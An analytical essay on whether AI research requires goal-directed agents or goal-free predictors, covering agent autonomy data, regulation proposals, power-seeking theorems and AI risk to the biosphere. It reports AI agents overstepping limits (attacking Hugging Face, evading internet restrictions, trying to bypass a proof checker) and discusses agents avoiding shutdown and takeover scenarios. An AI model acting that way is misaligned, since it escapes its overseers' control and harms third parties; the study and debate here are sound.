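Developers can reward research only if they have some way to judge it. In an essay on automating research into AI safety, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith divides research by how people evaluate it. What he calls "number go up" research has a precise measure of success, such as how accurately a model predicts internet text. Normal science also requires people to judge whether someone ran an experiment well and which explanation fits the rest of the data. Carlsmith thinks people are fairly good at this because they can run more experiments and check the mathematics. In conceptual research, such as philosophy or long-range forecasting, people can do little except think and argue, and they often still disagree.

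Carlsmith is more optimistic about automating experimental work on AI safety than conceptual work. The automated experimenters could test ways of checking the conceptual work, for example by studying whether debates between AI systems help people reach the right answer. He also suggests that people could evaluate research as it appears and intervene only when they find a problem, instead of holding up every piece until they approve it. That would relax Barnett and Gillen's eight-minute limit, provided that people found the problems before they caused harm.

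How hard research is to check is separate from how much steering it requires. A computer can check a proof in seconds that took someone months to find, and a model can write a philosophical essay in one go that experts will never agree about. The difficulty of checking affects a model's goals mainly through training. Developers can reward right answers where there is a fixed measurement, but for conceptual research they may have to rely on people's approval alone.

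Barnett and Gillen make a similar distinction. They think training against known answers might produce useful theorems and algorithms even from an AI with the wrong goals. They don't expect it to work for choosing research directions, which involves many small decisions that are hard to check. A predictor would not be rewarded for approval, but its answers to conceptual questions would also be hard to check, because the data contain few established facts about those questions.

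### Systems that do part of the work

Protein-structure predictors such as Google DeepMind's AlphaFold come closest to doing research without pursuing goals. Developers train these systems on structures that laboratories have measured. Given a new protein, the systems estimate its structure and how reliable that estimate is. Biologists still choose which protein to study and decide how to use the result.

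AlphaEvolve, another Google DeepMind system, uses evolutionary search, which adds a target. A language model suggests changes to a program, a fixed test scores each version, and the best versions go into the next round. The loop is goal-directed by the behavioural definition, since it can reach a high score from many starting programs and recover from bad changes. But people wrote the test and can read it, and the search stops when they stop running it. This approach works only where somebody can write a good test, and the search will favour programs that exploit any mistake in the test.

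Mathematicians can test formal proofs very strictly with Lean, a program that checks every step. The research group Epoch AI has used it to measure how well AI does on Erdős problems, which were posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), these problems had already become an informal measure of AI's mathematical ability. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes a more systematic measure. Bloom chose 68 of 652 open problems for their interest and difficulty, and each AI had to prove or disprove the conjectures on its own.

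OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, one of the five models tested, solved two of the 68 problems, a score of 3%. A model gets one attempt at each problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours of working time (Epoch AI, 2026). By 29 October 2026, 17 of the problems had solutions, counting those found with or without AI.

A month before the benchmark appeared, OpenAI announced that an internal version of Astra had solved ten problems that had seen no progress on the main result for at least ten years. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) reported OpenAI's claim that each solution cost less than $2,000, and noted that the company hadn't said how many other problems it had tried without success. The ten solutions support what Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) calls an existence proof that AI can make highly significant contributions to mathematics. The benchmark is better evidence of how often AI succeeds,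 because it also counts failures.

People also did some of the work on the ten problems. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's statement that people used the same model to turn the arguments into manuscripts. The news site SiliconANGLE (2026) points out that mathematicians still have to confirm that each formal statement matches the original problem and decide whether the result matters. An earlier mistake shows why these checks are necessary. In October 2025, an OpenAI executive claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems, but it had only found existing solutions in papers that Bloom didn't know about.

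These results partly support the comparison with chess. A model can spend up to three days on a conjecture, trying one approach after another, and its target lies entirely within mathematics. Barnett and Gillen's examples of large-scale science include the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. If AI could find such proofs without seeking anything outside mathematics, at least one of their hard tasks would not lead to the danger they describe.

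But the model does pursue a goal during the attempt, and nobody has tested what else it might pursue. The problem also stays closed only if the model can't bypass the checker, which OpenAI's agents tried to do in their cybersecurity test.

### Agents that run for hours or days

Other agents do several steps of research in succession. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026), the company now has an automated "research intern", which carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's agents were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day that a person in its research organisation worked.

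The AI systems often needed help. In the six months that OpenAI examined, people intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI calls its measurements preliminary. It used an AI system to classify the outcomes and excluded uncertain ones.

OpenAI also sorted the agents' output by stage of research. Code was the largest category in January, and every category had grown by August, but high-level planning was still a minimal fraction of the total. People still set priorities and decided which results to pursue. The small share of planning may be misleading, however, because OpenAI measured the amount of text, and a one-page plan can determine what goes into thousands of pages of code.

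When agents do 3.1 days of work for each day of human work, a person has about 77 minutes for every four hours that an agent runs, nearly ten times as long as in Barnett and Gillen's example. An hour of an agent's time may, however, be worth much more or less than an hour of a person's. We therefore can't tell from current agents whether human direction would fail at a speed-up of 30.

Anthropic also reports that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February, by an index the company introduced in September. People supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate it, so the measurement isn't independent. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports progress on a more limited task, in which a model is given the code and data behind a published paper and has to reproduce the results. AI systems succeeded about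 20% of the time in 2024 and were close to the maximum score 15 months later.

Reproducing a paper doesn't require a new idea. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents could answer a research question without a paper to follow. They gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, along with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The researchers who had written the papers graded the results. The agents did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on either question, and the graders rejected both results.

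Two papers are a very small sample, but the pattern is surprising if research mainly requires goal pursuit. The agents managed the engineering alone, though it is the step with the most obstacles. They did badly at the parts that depend on ideas and judgement, where prediction seemed to be enough. Perhaps the agents lacked something other than goal pursuit. Or perhaps good ideas come from directing a project over many days, abandoning weak lines of work and returning to the question, and the agents did this poorly. We can't tell from the grades alone which explanation is right.

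### A fair comparison

All of these agents pursue goals because developers built them to. Their successes show that pursuing goals works for a growing share of research, but not that it is necessary, since they weren't compared with similar systems that lack goals. AlphaFold is equally weak evidence that goals are unnecessary, because it does only one step of the research process.

To compare the two approaches fairly, researchers could start with two copies of the same pretrained model. They would train one as an agent by rewarding it for the results of research tasks. The other would be a predictor that learns only from fixed records, and ordinary code would use its estimates to choose tests, run them and respond to faults. Both would need the same tools, unpublished questions and total budget for training and use. In a stricter version, researchers would train the predictor from scratch,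 as Bengio and colleagues intend.

The researchers would have to count human help carefully. If a person rescues the predictor's project ten times a day, that person is directing the work, and the result is little evidence of what the system can do without goals. They would have to count the agent's help too, since people intervened in so many of OpenAI's longer tasks. The predictor would still depend on goal pursuit elsewhere if agents produced many of the solutions it learned from, as the chess classifier depended on Stockfish.

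Both systems would also need to have received similar amounts of engineering effort. Carlsmith observes that AI is generally much better at tasks developers have worked hard to make it good at, and developers have put far more of that work into agents than into predictors with explicit code around them.

People who don't know which system produced which result should then grade the work, as the original researchers did for Kirgis and colleagues, but on many more questions. If the agent answered 10 of 20 questions and the predictor answered 5 of 20, a difference at least that large would occur about 19% of the time even if the two were equally good. With 100 questions each and the same proportions, such a difference would very rarely occur by chance.

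Nobody can run the strict version until someone works out how to sort the facts from the claims, but a rough version is possible with existing models. The rough version would be most useful if its questions took anywhere from a few hours to several months to answer, because Soares and his critics disagree most about long tasks. If the predictor matched the agent on month-long projects with little human help, research on that scale would not require a trained system with goals of its own. If the predictor fell behind by the same amount on projects of every length, the cause might be poor engineering. A gap that grew steadily with project length would be much better evidence for Soares.

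## Whether people would build systems without goals and keep them that way

Even if a predictor did as well as an agent on month-long research projects, people would still have to choose it, and keep choosing it while their competitors used agents. When Karnofsky proposed tool AI in 2012, some people had already told him that competitors would build agents anyway. The essayist Gwern Branwen developed that objection in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, arguing that agents will be both more profitable and more intelligent than tools.

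### The cost of approving every step

Using an AI as a tool is slow because people need time to check its work. If a plan has 100 steps, and each step takes a machine one minute to do and a person ten minutes to check and approve, checking adds 1,000 minutes to 100 minutes of work.

| Machine time per step | Total with approval of every step | Total without approval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 1,100 minutes | 100 minutes |
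| 6 seconds | 1,010 minutes | 10 minutes |

Suppose that when a person uses a machine as a tool, the person's part of the task takes ten times as long as the machine's. An agent that needs only the machine's time finishes 11 times sooner. If the machine becomes ten times faster, the person with the tool saves only 8% of the total time, while the agent is now 101 times as fast as the person with the tool. Branwen cites Amdahl's law, which implies that speeding up one part of a process helps less and less as the other parts take up more of the total time. In high-frequency trading, for example, if a person accounts for half the delay in each decision, no improvement to the program can make decisions more than twice as fast.

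Approval also costs money. At $60 an hour, 1,000 minutes of checking costs $1,000. If an unsupervised agent made a serious mistake in 5% of plans, and the person would have caught every one, approval would be worth paying for only if a mistake cost more than $20,000. A mistake might well cost that much at a pumping station, but probably not on a draft web page. If the person caught only half the mistakes, the threshold would rise to $40,000. Branwen thinks human checking loses value as machines improve. In "advanced chess", where people play with help from programs, he says that from about 2007 wins increasingly came from the opposing human's mistakes, such as clicking on the wrong square.

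One compromise is for a person to review the work only at certain points. If the person spends an hour on the plan at the start and ten minutes on each of five later checks, the project takes 210 minutes. That is about twice as long as the agent needs alone, but less than a fifth of the time it would take with approval at every step. Between checks, however, the system has to deal with surprises by itself.

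This is strictly an argument for autonomy, and a system can act without approval while having very little goal-directedness. A trading program, for example, may follow a few fixed rules very fast. But on a long project, if people aren't there to deal with the surprises that Soares describes, the system has to. The pressure to remove people from such projects is therefore also pressure to make the system more goal-directed.

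Branwen concedes that laws and the fear of rare disasters may slow or even stop the adoption of agents, though he expects that the pressure to use them will remain.

### Learning by choosing what to look at

Branwen also argues that agents will be better at learning, so tools will fall behind even at answering questions. A program that has seen 99 photographs of dogs and one of a cat would learn more from a second cat photograph than from a hundredth dog photograph, and a program that can choose its own data can select the second cat photograph.

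Choosing each test after seeing the last result can be a very large advantage. Suppose a laboratory wants to find, to the nearest degree, the temperature between 0 and 1,000 degrees at which a chemical becomes unstable. It needs about 1,000 tests if it has to fix them all in advance, but only ten if it can start at 500 degrees and use each result to halve the remaining range.

But the halving rule is a line of code with no aim beyond finding the temperature. Branwen uses "action" broadly enough to include a network's internal choice of which parts of its input to concentrate on, which language models make whenever they predict a word. Many of his examples therefore support letting a system direct its own computation and choose its own data. Designers can allow much of that without rewarding the system for its effects on the world.

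His examples of physical skill and games are harder to answer. A robot arm that moves at random will almost never grip anything, so a record of its movements contains almost no successes to learn from. An arm that tries a movement, sees the result and adjusts the next one can make progress. Similarly, AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves of human Go players, then rose from professional to superhuman strength by playing against itself. A predictor could learn from records of such attempts, but something else would have to produce those records, as Stockfish did for the chess classifier.

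Branwen also gives a short proof that the best agent can never be worse than the best tool, because an agent can always choose to only answer questions. The proof assumes the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help. It covers performance but not the harm from accidents. A hospital might accept slightly worse answers from a system that can't change a patient's prescription.

### A plan to turn the tool into an agent

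Even an organisation that started with a tool might not keep it as one. In *Tools want to become agents*, the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong imagines asking a tool for the best plan to reach a goal with its owner's resources. One of those resources is the tool itself, which may be more capable than anyone on the staff. So for almost any goal, the best plan may be to turn the tool into an agent with that goal, and the more intelligent the tool, the better this plan becomes. This might happen without being stated in the plan, either as a side effect or through arrangements that lead people to consult the tool constantly and always do what it recommends.

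Commenters objected that a tool is passive, so someone who asks it to do a limited task and stop would not expect it to create agents, just as someone who asks Google Maps the way to Tunbridge Wells doesn't get directions to Timbuktu. Armstrong replied that even if a tool stops after suggesting a plan, the plan can still be one that makes it an agent. He said he could easily invent a simple case of this, and that the real question was how far such a case applies to the world.

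A tool can propose a plan without wanting to carry it out, so Armstrong's title and his description of a tool as "motivated" suggest more than his argument needs. Suppose a city asks a predictor how best to finish its pumping station on time. The predictor estimates a 70% chance of success if the engineer approves every order, and 90% if the city connects the predictor to its purchasing system and lets it order parts automatically. The predictor may have no preference between these plans. But if its estimates are right, reporting them honestly gives the city a reason to turn the predictor into an agent. The city could exclude such plans when it asks the question, but it would then be accepting a chance of success 20 percentage points lower.

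People might also take many small steps in this direction. One commenter asked Armstrong how to prevent this when "each little bit seems like a good idea at the time".

### How little code it takes

A short loop of ordinary code can turn a predictor into an agent without changing the predictor itself, as the rule for choosing moves did with the chess classifier. A programmer needs perhaps a few dozen lines, plus a connection to whatever the loop will control, such as a bank account or a laboratory.

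Therefore, even if we proved that the predictor has no goals, we still wouldn't know what the combined system will do, because that depends on the people who write the goal into the loop. A developer that keeps the predictor on its own computers can check each request and cut off customers who misuse the predictor, but it can do neither if anyone can download a copy.

A simple loop may not produce a good agent, because small errors accumulate over a long task. An agent trained on long tasks might do much better. But as predictors improve, so will the agents people can make from them.

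The physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) argues in *Keep the Future Human* for building tools instead of autonomous general systems, but he acknowledges in a note that it may be hard to create a very general and capable system that people can't easily make autonomous. The possible remedies he mentions are to train systems with deliberately weakened planning or to build question-answering systems that avoid questions about what to do. Either would make the system less useful to the city engineer, who wants advice on what to do.

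### How far companies already rely on agents

*The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026) reports a survey by the consultancy McKinsey in which 40% of respondents from companies with more than $1 billion in revenue said their companies were scaling up AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. Among smaller companies the share stayed at 22%. Adoption has gone further among programmers. Anthropic reports that the share of projects on the code-hosting site GitHub with signs of coding agents has more than doubled since late 2025, and that users of its own agent, Claude Code, use it for an average of 20 hours a week.

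Claude Code is also a test of Branwen's prediction about approval. It used to require users' approval for many kinds of action, and by June 2026 nearly half of its active command-line users had written rules that let some commands run without it. On 14 August Anthropic began making "auto mode" the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans. In this mode an automated check decides whether each action goes ahead. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users had been approving 97% of requests, many probably by reflex. Team and business customers who adopted auto mode completed about 25% more sets of code changes. These are the company's own figures, and the customers who adopted auto mode may already have been more productive.

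The same users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code showed them. This suggests that people stop checking each small action sooner than they stop checking the overall direction. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, which reports on an earlier Anthropic study, describes a similar pattern. Experienced users let the agent work for long periods without approving each step but interrupted it more often during complex tasks.

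Outside programming, many companies use agents but give them little authority. A November PYMNTS study found that 89% of large American companies used agentic AI, but 78% would limit agents to reading company directories, and only 20% would let them complete tasks, with or without approval. Trust in agents can also fall. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports on surveys of organisations that use autonomous agents. In July, 75% said they already let some changes to live software go ahead after automated tests alone, or were preparing to within a year. In August, 56% did. Such a large drop in a month may partly reflect who answered, but it isn't consistent with a steady move towards autonomy.

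Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) accept in *From AGI to ASI* that a superhuman system could in theory have no goals of its own. But they note that human feedback is slow and expensive, and think the systems with the greatest impact will probably be fully autonomous agents. Most of these researchers work at Google DeepMind, which builds agents itself. Their prediction is a judgement about incentives, and the surveys support only part of it. Companies want agents, but so far many want agents with narrow permissions.

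### Why one safe system may not be enough

Competition matters even to a developer who would accept a less profitable system. In his 2021 debate with Ngo, Yudkowsky argued that a safe system is of little help if it is too weak to affect what others do. He expected that, even if events went well, only a few developers would have human-level general AI for the first three months to two years. After that, too many people would have it, and one of them would make it powerful enough to destroy the world. Someone would have to use that time to prevent this. His example of a large enough act was melting all the world's graphics processors, the chips that AI depends on, though he didn't present it as the best plan. An AI that could do this would be dangerous, but one that could only summarise documents wouldn't stop someone else from destroying the world.

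Restraint by one developer does little to reduce the overall risk. Suppose, for illustration, that ten developers each have a 5% chance per year of building a system that escapes control, and that these chances are independent. The chance that at least one does within a year is about 40%. If one developer switches to a completely safe design, that chance falls only to about 37%. If a rule instead reduces each developer's chance to 1%, the overall chance falls to about 10%.

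The most direct reply is that states can agree on limits and enforce them by law, without needing a superhuman system to impose them. Yudkowsky said he knew of no act within human power that would be enough, and he doubted that any sufficient act was politically acceptable. That was a judgement about politics in 2021, and governments could prove it wrong. But Genewein and colleagues also describe harmonised international standards as an elusive and perhaps unrealistic target, because states that adopt powerful technologies tend to gain influence over those that don't. If only some countries impose rules, developers may move to the others.

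Another reply is that a goal-free predictor could make other people's agents safer by serving as the guardrail that Bengio proposes. This would also weaken Branwen's economic argument. If an automated check took six seconds per step, the 100-step plan would take 110 minutes, compared with 1,100 when a person approves every step. Anthropic's auto mode suggests that companies will accept such a check when it saves time. But the guardrail protects only against agents whose owners install it, and a reckless developer could leave it out. A law or some other measure would also have to make people use it.

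### The pauses of 2026

Developers sometimes paused training or shelved a release in 2026. OpenAI paused some of the reinforcement learning for its latest models for two weeks after its agents attacked Hugging Face, Axios reported in August. In late August Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. In September an OpenAI agent got round a restriction on internet access during training. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI then paused other training, evaluation and use of its most capable models with tools. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

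So companies in a close race will sometimes accept a delay. The shelved release also somewhat supports Grace's view that developers don't want systems that pursue a task beyond what their owners allow.

But each of these decisions followed an incident or a bad test result, and the companies themselves decided when the danger had passed. A less visible problem might not have stopped them. The companies also kept expanding the use of other agents. Anthropic made auto mode the default in the same month it announced its pause. The pauses were meant to make agents safe enough to continue with, so they are not evidence that a company would give up agents for predictors.

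### A proposal to permit tools and restrict autonomy

Aguirre wants governments to change the incentives. He distinguishes autonomy, generality and intelligence, and thinks the most serious risks come from systems that are high in all three. Autonomy here means acting independently, which regulators can observe more easily than goal-directedness. His proposal would still let developers build many powerful systems that lack one of the three.

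| System | What it lacks | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Self-driving car | Generality | Existing regulation and ordinary liability |
| Trustworthy personal assistant of limited ability | High intelligence | Ordinary liability |
| Very capable system that only answers questions | Autonomy | Ordinary liability |
| General system that does expert work on its own | Nothing | Strict liability and the toughest licensing rules |

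Under strict liability, a company is responsible for the harm its product does even if nobody can prove it was careless. Aguirre would also let an injured person hold any of the companies involved responsible, with personal criminal liability in some cases. He hopes companies would then choose not to build fully autonomous general systems until they could show the systems were safe. Courts could apply strict liability sooner than a new agency could write detailed rules. Later, developers would need licences, and they would have to give quantitative safety guarantees before they began developing the most capable systems.

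He also proposes limits on computing, starting at 10²⁷ operations for everything that goes into a model's output and 10²⁰ operations per second while it runs. One company makes the machines that etch advanced AI chips and another manufactures most of the chips, so governments could verify the limits through a handful of firms. The chips could also report their location, or stop working if their licence isn't renewed.

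Aguirre admits that computing limits will weaken over time. He notes that in image recognition, the computing needed for a given performance has fallen by a factor of 2.5 each year. If the same were true of the most capable systems, one that needs 10²⁷ operations now would need only about 10²⁵ in five years. Another drawback is that the limits would restrict a large predictor as much as a large agent.

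The liability rules do treat the two differently, but they depend on a predictor staying passive. A developer could get the lighter treatment for a system that only answers questions, and a customer could then add the loop. Regulators would therefore have to consider what people can easily turn a system into, as well as what it does on delivery. Aguirre recommends assuming that if people can remove the safeguards from a widely available model, somebody will.

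He also accepts that his plan would delay some cures for disease, which he considers a real drawback. He thinks the delay is justified because people can still build more autonomous systems later, once they know how to control them, but may be unable to undo a disaster. Genewein and colleagues report the opposing argument that delays to medicine, climate science and economic growth could destabilise societies.

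For the plan to work, at least the United States and China must each decide that building superintelligence is against its own interests, and then make an agreement that others can join. Aguirre points out that armies have chosen not to create genetically engineered soldiers, though they probably could. But he concedes that attempts to stop major powers from developing a technology they strongly want have a poor record.

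## What the distinction means for AI as a risk to the biosphere

Most writing about the kind of disaster Aguirre wants to prevent focuses on human deaths or the loss of human control. A few writers argue that advanced AI also threatens the biosphere, which is all life on Earth and the conditions it depends on.

*Would "artificial superintelligence" lead to the end of life on Earth?* (Torres, 2022) calls superintelligence an environmental risk because the usual reasons for expecting it to kill people also apply to other living things. In *AI risk as a global environmental problem*, a talk to European computer scientists, Häggström (2023) proposed that developers should not build their next system if they fear it could wipe out humanity and the biosphere, even if they think a rival is building the same thing.

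### How pursuing a goal could end all life

The argument is that a very capable system pursuing a goal will acquire more energy and matter, because most goals are easier to reach with more of both. Torres imagines people asking a superintelligence to solve the Riemann hypothesis, an open problem in mathematics, and the system turning the whole planet into a computer to do it. Machines don't need breathable air, fresh water or mild temperatures. If nothing stops the system from expanding, it will eventually eliminate them, even if harm is not its goal.

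Soares, in *But why would the AI kill us?*, considers why an AI with no concern for life might destroy it. The AI could burn living things for energy. It could take the Sun apart or surround it with collectors, which would freeze Earth. It might also want to get rid of people because they could build a second superintelligence to compete with it. This last reason applies only to people, since the AI could kill them without destroying the forests.

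Burning the biosphere would yield little energy compared with sunlight. Soares recalls that a square metre of the biosphere contains about ten times as much energy as a day's sunlight on the same area, but says he hasn't checked this for years. Averaged over the planet, the ratio is closer to two. Living things contain roughly 550 billion tonnes of carbon, and burning them all would release about 2 × 10²² joules. Earth absorbs about half that from the Sun each day. Soares would reply that an AI system can use both sources, as long as burning the biosphere yields more energy than it takes.

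Only some of the argument depends on the AI having goals.

| Link in the argument | Needs goal-directedness in the AI? | What could break it |
|---|---|---|
| A very capable system pursues a goal | Yes | A capable predictor without goals |
| More energy and matter serve most goals | Yes, because it is a claim about goals | Goals that a small amount satisfies |
| The system seeks them without limit | Yes | Other things it values, including instructions to stop |
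| Machines don't need the conditions of life | No | Dependence on people for power, parts and repairs |
| Unchecked expansion removes those conditions | No | Expansion into space, or limits on heat and land use |

The last two links would also hold if people directed the machines. For now, though, machines depend indirectly on the conditions that support life, because people mine the metals, make the chips and repair the power lines, and people need air and crops. A system that ruined the biosphere before it could replace those people would soon stop working.

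### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to prove a version of the second link in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They model the world as a finite number of states, with actions that lead from one to another. A reward function gives each state a number, and an optimal agent follows whichever path earns the most reward over time.

They define the power of a state roughly as the average reward that an optimal agent could earn from there, over many possible reward functions. By this definition, an agent with more options has more power. Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. A shut-down agent stays in one state forever and earns 0.5 per step on average. An agent that can choose between two states and stay in the better one earns about 0.67, the average of the higher of two random numbers.

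The main theorems concern what "most" reward functions favour. Suppose an agent will end up in one of three states, Off, A or B, and the rewards 3, 2 and 1 can be assigned to them in any order. Off gets the 3 in two of the six possible assignments. In the other four, the agent does best by staying on. If staying on could lead to 1,000 end states instead of two, and all the rewards were different, Off would be best in only one in 1,001 assignments.

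Turner and colleagues prove a general version of this, under certain conditions on how the states connect. If one option leads to everything another leads to, apart from the names of the states, then at least as many reward assignments favour the first as favour the second. Agents that maximise their average reward over the long run also tend to avoid shutdown, since a shut-down agent can't reach any other end state.

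The result applies to any reward function or probability distribution over reward functions, but only after all these reassignments. It doesn't establish that a particular reward function makes an agent avoid shutdown. For example, the agent shuts down if the designers give Off the 3. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to choose good reward functions, but think it may be hard to find ones that don't encourage harmful power-seeking.

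The theorems also concern agents that act optimally and observe the whole state of their world, and no trained system does either outside a toy problem. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) extends the result to many decision-makers that are not optimal. The extended result requires only that the system be retargetable, which roughly means that changing a setting changes what the system aims for.

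Neither result establishes that AI will use up the planet. The 2019 paper conjectures that optimal agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. It also says that nobody yet understands formally when power-seeking agents disempower the agents around them.

The reasoning about options can favor either preserving the biosphere or using it up. In Turner and colleagues' example of a robot in a room with a vase, optimal agents tend not to break the vase straight away, because breaking it leaves them fewer options. A living planet is much harder to restore than a vase, so an agent that wants to keep its options open has some reason to leave the planet alone. But it also has a reason to use the planet's matter and energy for other things, and the theorems don't determine which reason is stronger.

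### Whether real systems would seek resources without limit

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow doubts in *Instrumental Divergence* that most goals lead to the pursuit of resources. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia whose desires are a random sample from all possible desires. He finds that Sia is more likely to make choices that leave less to chance, preserve her present desires or allow her more choices later. He finds no general bias towards survival, self-improvement or acquiring resources.

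The bias towards having more choices can be strong. Suppose Sia is offered a different prize on each of ten days and the game ends when she takes one. If her desires are random, each prize has a one in ten chance of being her favourite, so there is a 90% chance that she waits on the first day. This resembles the result about shutdown, but Gallow shows that the same bias can also lead her to risk her life. If she can either take a safe option that ends the game or play Russian roulette and face the same choice again whenever she survives, she is more likely to play Russian roulette.

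Gallow and Turner's group reach different conclusions partly because they assume different things about what an agent can care about. Turner's group attaches rewards to states of the world. Gallow also lets the agent, Sia, care about what she does to reach those states. Suppose she can either keep calculating the digits of pi or stop to seize more computers. More computers would give her more digits later, but she may dislike stopping. If her desires are random in Gallow's sense, she is equally likely to prefer either option.

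Neither assumption describes a trained system well. A random preference about every detail of how events unfold is more like Shah's twitching robot than anything a company would build. A system trained to produce digits would presumably care about digits and little else, and more computers would help it. But developers might also train it to care how it gets them. Gallow accepts that training for a task makes a desire to do that task more likely, but sets this aside because he is testing an argument that assumes we know nothing about Sia's desires. He concludes that it takes empirical work to find out what AI systems will want, if anything.

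Gallow also points out that something can be more likely than its alternatives and still be unlikely. People who pick a number between one and a billion choose 500,000,000 more often than 456,034, but hardly anyone chooses either. In a discussion of an earlier draft, he said he had no idea whether Sia would favour power-seeking plans overall, because there are more of them but their results are less predictable.

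Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims: that power may be useful for many goals, that agents may pursue it, and that they may pursue it so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. Thorstad finds money useful for many purposes, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about states, which seek power without necessarily destroying every competitor. The claim that AI would destroy the biosphere is stronger still, since a system could take control from people and leave most species alone.

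Thorstad also tests the theorems with a thought experiment in which developers replace the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a huge network of states where the agent does harmless things such as counting sheep and which it can never leave. Dreamland now has the most options, so most assignments of reward favour going there. If real agents would go, developers have an easy way to make them safe. If real agents would notice that all these states are much alike and stay out, counting states is a poor guide to what agents do, and we can't use it to predict that they will avoid shutdown. This is a good objection to the counting, but it doesn't affect the simpler point that a system can't finish a task after somebody has switched it off.

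Another of Thorstad's arguments concerns moral understanding. Torres imagines a superintelligence that is told to bring about world peace and launches every nuclear weapon, because without people there would be no wars. Thorstad doubts that a system able to understand instructions would make that kind of mistake. He asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, and it refused and explained why this would be wrong. Its answer is better evidence of what the model knows than of what a system would do after a lot of reinforcement learning. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, could probably have explained why they shouldn't do it.

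### How much heat a machine economy could add

Whatever a machine is for, nearly all the energy it uses ends up as heat. A large enough machine economy would therefore warm the planet even if it burned no fossil fuel.

People use a little over 600 exajoules of energy a year. Averaged over the year's 31.6 million seconds, this is about 20 terawatts (TW), or 20 trillion watts. Sunlight arrives at 1,361 watts per square metre, and Earth intercepts as much of it as a flat disc of the same radius (6,371 km) would, or about 174,000 TW. Earth reflects about 30% of this and absorbs the remaining 122,000 TW.

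Suppose machines release heat equal to a tenth of the sunlight Earth absorbs, perhaps from nuclear fusion. This is 12,200 TW, or about 610 times present energy use. To stay at a steady temperature, Earth would have to radiate 10% more energy into space, and the energy a body radiates rises with the fourth power of its absolute temperature. Earth now radiates like a body at about 255 kelvin (K), or −18°C. Its new radiating temperature would be

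255 × 1.1^(1/4) ≈ 261 K

which is about 6 K higher.

| Added heat, as a share of absorbed sunlight | Multiple of present energy use | Rise in radiating temperature | Time at 3% growth a year | Time if use doubles every year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 61 | 0.6 K | 139 years | 6 years |
| 10% | 610 | 6 K | 217 years | 9 years |
| 100% | 6,100 | 48 K | 295 years | 13 years |

These temperatures leave out feedbacks, such as the extra water vapour that warm air holds, so the surface would probably warm by more than 6 K. Spread over the planet, 12,200 TW is about 24 watts per square metre, roughly six times the effect of doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. The central estimate is about 3 K of warming per doubling, so simple scaling suggests 18 K. That is far outside the range where the estimate is reliable, but warming anywhere near that much would make large areas too hot for people and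 many other animals. Some microbes would survive, since they already live at much higher temperatures.

The example leaves out some ways to reduce the damage. Solar panels on the ground add little heat, because Earth would have absorbed most of that sunlight anyway, but they take light from plants. Machines in space could release their heat there.

At 3% growth, the extra heat takes about 78 years to rise from 1% of absorbed sunlight to 10%, so people would have decades to react. If energy use doubled every year, the same rise would take a little over three years. Nobody knows whether machines could build power stations and factories that fast. If they could, the danger would be the same whether the growth served a system's own goal or a company's sales target.

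### Whether a system would spare Earth

Some people expect that a superintelligence with no use for humanity would leave Earth and expand elsewhere. *The Robot, the Puppet Master, and the Psychohistorian* puts their view as "why bother with little old Earth?" Earth receives only about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light. Soares answers that a completely indifferent system has no reason to choose between Earth and everything else, because it can take both.

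In a comment on Soares's post, Christiano questioned the assumption of complete indifference. He guessed that killing everyone would gain an AI between a billionth and a trillionth more resources, and that keeping Earth livable for people would slow its expansion by about a month. Because these differences are so small, even a slight preference for or against keeping people alive would decide the matter. By his estimate, a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people spend far more than that on preserving the environment or on respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist. He sees many ways for an AI to end up caring a little about the civilisation that made it.

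Yudkowsky replies that an owner may refuse to give something up even when he would barely miss it. A billionaire with $170 billion doesn't give $77 to every stranger who asks, though that is about the same fraction of his fortune as the fraction of the Sun's light that reaches Earth. He argues that a system would spare Earth only if it had that goal, and that developers don't know how to give it one. Soares agrees, and thinks making an AI care even slightly is almost as hard as giving it entirely the right goals.

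The comparison shows that being able to spare something easily isn't reason enough to give it up, but Christiano had not claimed that it was. Also, the stranger is asking for a gift, and a billionaire who wouldn't give a stranger $77 might well forgo $77 to avoid killing him. The disagreement is about how likely training is to leave an AI with some slight concern for humans. Soares considers it moderately likely that an AI would care a little about something like humans. He thinks such an AI might make an altered copy of humanity that suited its tastes, much as people who protect wild places might change them to reduce animal suffering.

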